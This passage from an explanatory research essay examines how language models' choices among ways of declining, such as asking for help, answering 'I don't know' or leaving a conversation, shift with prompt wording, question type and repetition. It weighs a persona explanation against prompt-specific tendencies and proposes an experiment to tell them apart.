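The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instructions and tested them with a required confidence of 100%, where Gemma should almost always have asked for help. Gemma asked more than 80% of the time with 13 of them, and the researchers used the one with which it asked 100% of the time. In the original, choosing "5" meant "you wish to seek the advice of an oracle LLM". In the chosen paraphrase, it meant "you wish to access an oracle LLM for help". Other words in the prompt changed too, but the task was the same.

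Picking the best of 20 prompts exaggerates how willing Gemma is to ask for help, but it doesn't explain why paraphrases with the same meaning produced such different results. A researcher who compared "I need assistance" with "I don't know" under the original instructions could have found that Gemma avoids asking for help, and one who used the paraphrase could have found the opposite.

The type of question also matters. GPT-4o never chose "I don't know" on MedQA but often did on GPQA, although the option and the penalty were the same. Difficulty probably accounts for some of this difference, and it would be reasonable for a model to decline harder questions more often. The effects of extra spaces, earlier refusals in a session and the method of leaving a conversation are harder to justify.

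Whether a model abstains can vary even when the context stays the same. On the logic puzzles, the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 1 abstained 19.5% of the time when it had one attempt. When they repeated the same prompt until it answered, up to 64 times, it left only 0.5% of the puzzles unanswered, and its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. It therefore eventually answered nearly all the puzzles it had first declined, usually correctly.

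An experiment on how context affects a model's preferences should repeat every prompt many times. If the order of preference varies as much between repetitions of one prompt as between different prompts, chance is enough to explain the inconsistency. If the order is stable for each prompt but differs between prompts, the context is responsible, though that doesn't explain why it has this effect.

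### Whether unstable choices are preferences

In the forum post about their experiments on leaving conversations, Ensign and colleagues argue that sensitivity to the prompt may reflect an unmeasured change of persona, the character that the model adopts. The same model can adopt many personas, and each might have stable preferences, but a new wording might bring out a different persona.

A small example shows how this could reverse an order. Suppose a model sometimes responds like a cautious nurse, who chooses "I need assistance" over "I don't know" 90% of the time, and sometimes like an exam candidate, who does so 10% of the time. With a prompt that brings out the nurse in 80% of sessions, the request for help wins

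$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

or 74% of the time. With a prompt that brings out the nurse in 20% of sessions, it wins only 26% of the time. The overall preference reverses although each character's preferences stay the same.

The opposing view is that there is no underlying preference. The position of an option, a familiar phrase and a word in the instructions each make some responses more likely, and together they produce a tendency that exists only for that prompt. Under the definition of a preference as a measurable tendency, the model still has a preference for each prompt, so the dispute is about whether anything more general connects these preferences.

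Position effects support this second view. Swapping two options strongly affected how often one small model left neutral conversations, and there is no obvious reason the swap would bring out a different character. But all 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested ranked sources of information transitively, so unstable choices about declining don't show that language models lack preferences altogether.

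The persona explanation can be tested only if researchers measure the persona separately from the choice. If they infer the persona from the choice, they can explain any reversal as a change of persona, and no result could count against the explanation.

One way to test whether changes in a model's general manner account for the inconsistency is to write 40 paraphrases of the same instructions and use each in two sets of sessions. In the first set, the model answers unrelated questions that reveal its manner, such as how much risk it accepts in advice about money or travel. In the second, it chooses between the ways of declining, with the options in every order. The researcher uses 20 of the paraphrases to estimate how manner relates to choice, then predicts the choices for the other 20 from the model's manner.

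If personas are responsible, paraphrases that produce a similar manner should also produce a similar order of preferences, and it should be possible to predict the order from the manner. If there is no underlying preference, manner should predict little of the order, while the position of the options and the exact wording of the prompt should predict more.

A further condition could assign the persona openly, for instance by telling the model that it is a cautious nurse. On the persona view, this should make the preference order more stable across paraphrases. Alone, that result would be weaker evidence than stability in the sessions with no assigned persona, because a model told to be a cautious nurse may ask for help just to play the part.
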